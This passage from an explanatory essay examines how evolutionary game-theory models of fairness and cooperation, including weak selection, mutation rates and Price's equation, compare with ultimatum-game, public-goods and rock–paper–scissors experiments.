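offer = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu) and demand = 1 / (2 + Nu).

When Nu, the population size times the mutation rate, is 3, the offer is 40 per cent and the demand 20 per cent, close to real averages. In a population of 100, that is a mutation rate of 3 per cent, but players on the 4 × 4 grid with no one to copy switched about 25 per cent of the time. At a mutation rate of 25 per cent, the demand would be only 4 per cent. The researchers chose the values that fit the ultimatum game rather than taking them from separate measurements of how people learn.

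An online experiment tested two predictions on 140 participants, who played for 40 cents. People who said it was unclear who around them was successful, a proxy for weak selection, made higher offers (p = 0.016) and higher demands (p = 0.029). People who considered first impressions unreliable, a proxy for high mutation, made higher offers (p = 0.031) but not higher demands. This pattern matches the model's predictions. However, each proxy was measured with a single question, and the experiment did not assign people to the surroundings they described. People who trust their own judgement less may offer more just to be safe.

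Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, make a more damaging objection. Mutants who draw their offers at random offer 50 per cent on average. If everyone offers 10 per cent and one newcomer in ten is a mutant, mutation alone lifts the average to 14 per cent. Selection pulls the average towards zero and mutation pulls it towards 50 per cent, so some intensity of selection will match almost any average in between. When they replaced the random mutants with small changes of up to 10 percentage points either way, offers and demands fell, and much weaker selection was needed to bring them back up. Rand and colleagues had also tried mutants close to their parents and reported qualitatively similar results, but similar results at a different intensity do not help to establish which intensity is right.

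Matching the averages also makes the models fit other features of the data worse. Under very weak selection and rare mutation, nearly everyone in the simulated population plays the same strategy at any one time, and that strategy drifts over the whole range. Real populations differ from each other much less than this implies, while people within a population differ much more. Models of this kind also predict that higher minimum demands should be less common, which experiments do not find. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that refusing low offers must bring some actual advantage. For example, proposers might learn who refuses and make those people better offers.

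The fitted result also holds only if selection is not too strong. Wu and colleagues found that the changes in ranking under stronger selection, described at the beginning, rapidly become more likely as the number of strategies grows, and the ultimatum game has a continuum of strategies. Rankings can even agree under very weak and very strong selection but differ in between, so checking both extremes is not enough. Rand and colleagues ran simulations across the whole range and found that fairness disappears at high intensities. Applying only their weak-selection formula to a population under stronger selection would give wrong results.

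Population structure adds to the difficulty because its effects depend on the intensity of selection. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) compares selection intensities on lattices and uneven networks and finds that weak selection largely removes the effects of the network. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) likewise finds that, in an ultimatum game between two species on a grid, playing with neighbours made a difference only when selection was stronger. A modeller who assumes weak selection because it fits human averages is therefore also assuming that networks matter little.

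### Differences between groups

Fowler and Christakis link the laboratory results to evolution in a different way. They suggest that cascades reduce differences within groups and increase those between them, since small early differences can make groups diverge. Both effects would favour altruism in a population divided into groups. They cite George Price for this but give no model.

Price's equation splits the change in average cooperation into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. Take the usual public goods game, with four players who contribute all or none of their 20 units, and let everyone have offspring in proportion to earnings. If offspring behave as their parents did,

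change in the share of cooperators = (12 × V_B − 20 × V_W) / average payoff,

where V_B is the variance between groups in the share of cooperators and V_W the average variance within groups. The 12 is how much more each member earns in a group where all contribute than in one where nobody does. The 20 is what a defector earns above a cooperator in the same group. Cooperation spreads only if more than 62.5 per cent of all variation lies between groups. In groups of four formed at random, the expected figure is 25 per cent.

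Two groups with four cooperators and four defectors between them make this concrete.

| Cooperators in each group | V_B | V_W | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 3 and 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 38% |
| 4 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 62% |

Defectors always do better than cooperators within a mixed group. In the last row no group is mixed, and cooperators have more offspring because they are grouped only with other cooperators.

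Suppose the groups start with 3 and 1 cooperators, and the odd one out in each group copies the majority, so that the groups now behave like those in the last row. If children learn the behaviour their parents ended up with, cooperation rises to 62 per cent. If children instead inherit their parents' original inclination, the lone defector in the more cooperative group passes on an inclination to defect, and the share of inclined cooperators rises only to 56 per cent. It still rises because the group that started with more cooperators became the successful one. If the groups start with 2 cooperators each and tip in opposite directions by chance, the share of inclined cooperators does not change, while learned cooperation still rises to 62 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest for culture, because a genetic version requires a group's success to reflect the inclinations its members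 were born with.

People may also have a genetic tendency to follow others, and Fowler and Christakis suggest that imitation may have evolved together with cooperation. But that tendency has the same problem as cooperation, because if three members of a group follow each other into contributing, a fourth who never follows and keeps everything earns 44 units to their 24.

The laboratory evidence supports only half of the argument, because following others reduces differences within a group but does not automatically increase differences between groups. If everyone in the groups with 3 and 1 cooperators moves halfway towards their group's average contribution, V_W falls by three quarters and V_B stays the same. Average contributions in the next generation would still fall slightly, from 50 to 49.3 per cent of the endowment. Groups diverge only by chance or if people move towards the majority's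 contribution instead of the average. Conditional cooperators also tend to give a little less than others, which pulls all groups towards zero and makes them more alike.

Fowler and Christakis's data come from groups that the experimenters reshuffled after every period. A cascade therefore carries influence from one group to the next and tends to even out differences between groups. The public goods games in Honduran villages are more relevant because groups there diverged onto lasting paths of high and low cooperation, but those games do not show that successful groups grow or that others copy them. The argument also does not extend to every kind of generosity. Rand and colleagues note that competition between groups cannot explain fairness in the ultimatum game, since a group whose members make and accept tiny offers earns as much on average as a fair one.

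### Laboratory time and evolutionary time

Theorists have used experiments to justify the assumption of weak selection. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014), for example, mentions recent results suggesting that people adjust their strategies with low intensity. Biologists have a separate reason to assume weak selection, which is that small differences in fitness drive most evolutionary change, as Altrock and Traulsen point out. Laboratory data cannot strengthen or weaken this reason.

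Cimini and Sánchez accept that comparing payoffs is an appropriate rule for biological evolution, where the payoff is reproductive success. Networks may therefore promote cooperation among organisms that inherit their strategies, even if they don't among students who respond to their neighbours' choices.

Evolutionary models match laboratory behaviour well when they describe how the players learn. In one experiment, 360 students in San Diego played 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors in groups of 12, each against all 11 others. A loss earned 0 points, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the group. Standard game theory predicts that players in every group will choose at random, with all three options equally likely.

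Evolutionary models predict that behaviour depends on how much a win pays. If too many people choose rock, paper earns more and becomes more common, then scissors, then rock again. These cycles shrink towards an even split when a win pays 4, but grow when it pays 1.1, because a tie is then nearly as good as a win and people who crowd onto one option lose little.

The experimenters counted how many of the 12 players would have had to change their choice to produce an even split. Random choice would give an average of 1.9, with 95 per cent of groups between 1.7 and 2.1. When a win paid 1.1, nine of ten groups were above this range. When it paid 2 or 4, 19 of 20 were within it. In the versions where players learned the group's average payoff, they were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice that had earned more than the average.

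The experiment could not distinguish between wins of 2 and 4 points, although some models predict a difference there too. It also did not identify the update rule, and simulated players who learned from their own results produced the same pattern as the replicator equation. The prediction succeeded partly because it requires only that choices with higher payoffs become more common, which happens under many rules for learning and reproduction. Predictions about cooperation in networks are harder to carry over, because they can reverse when players compare themselves with one neighbour instead of several.
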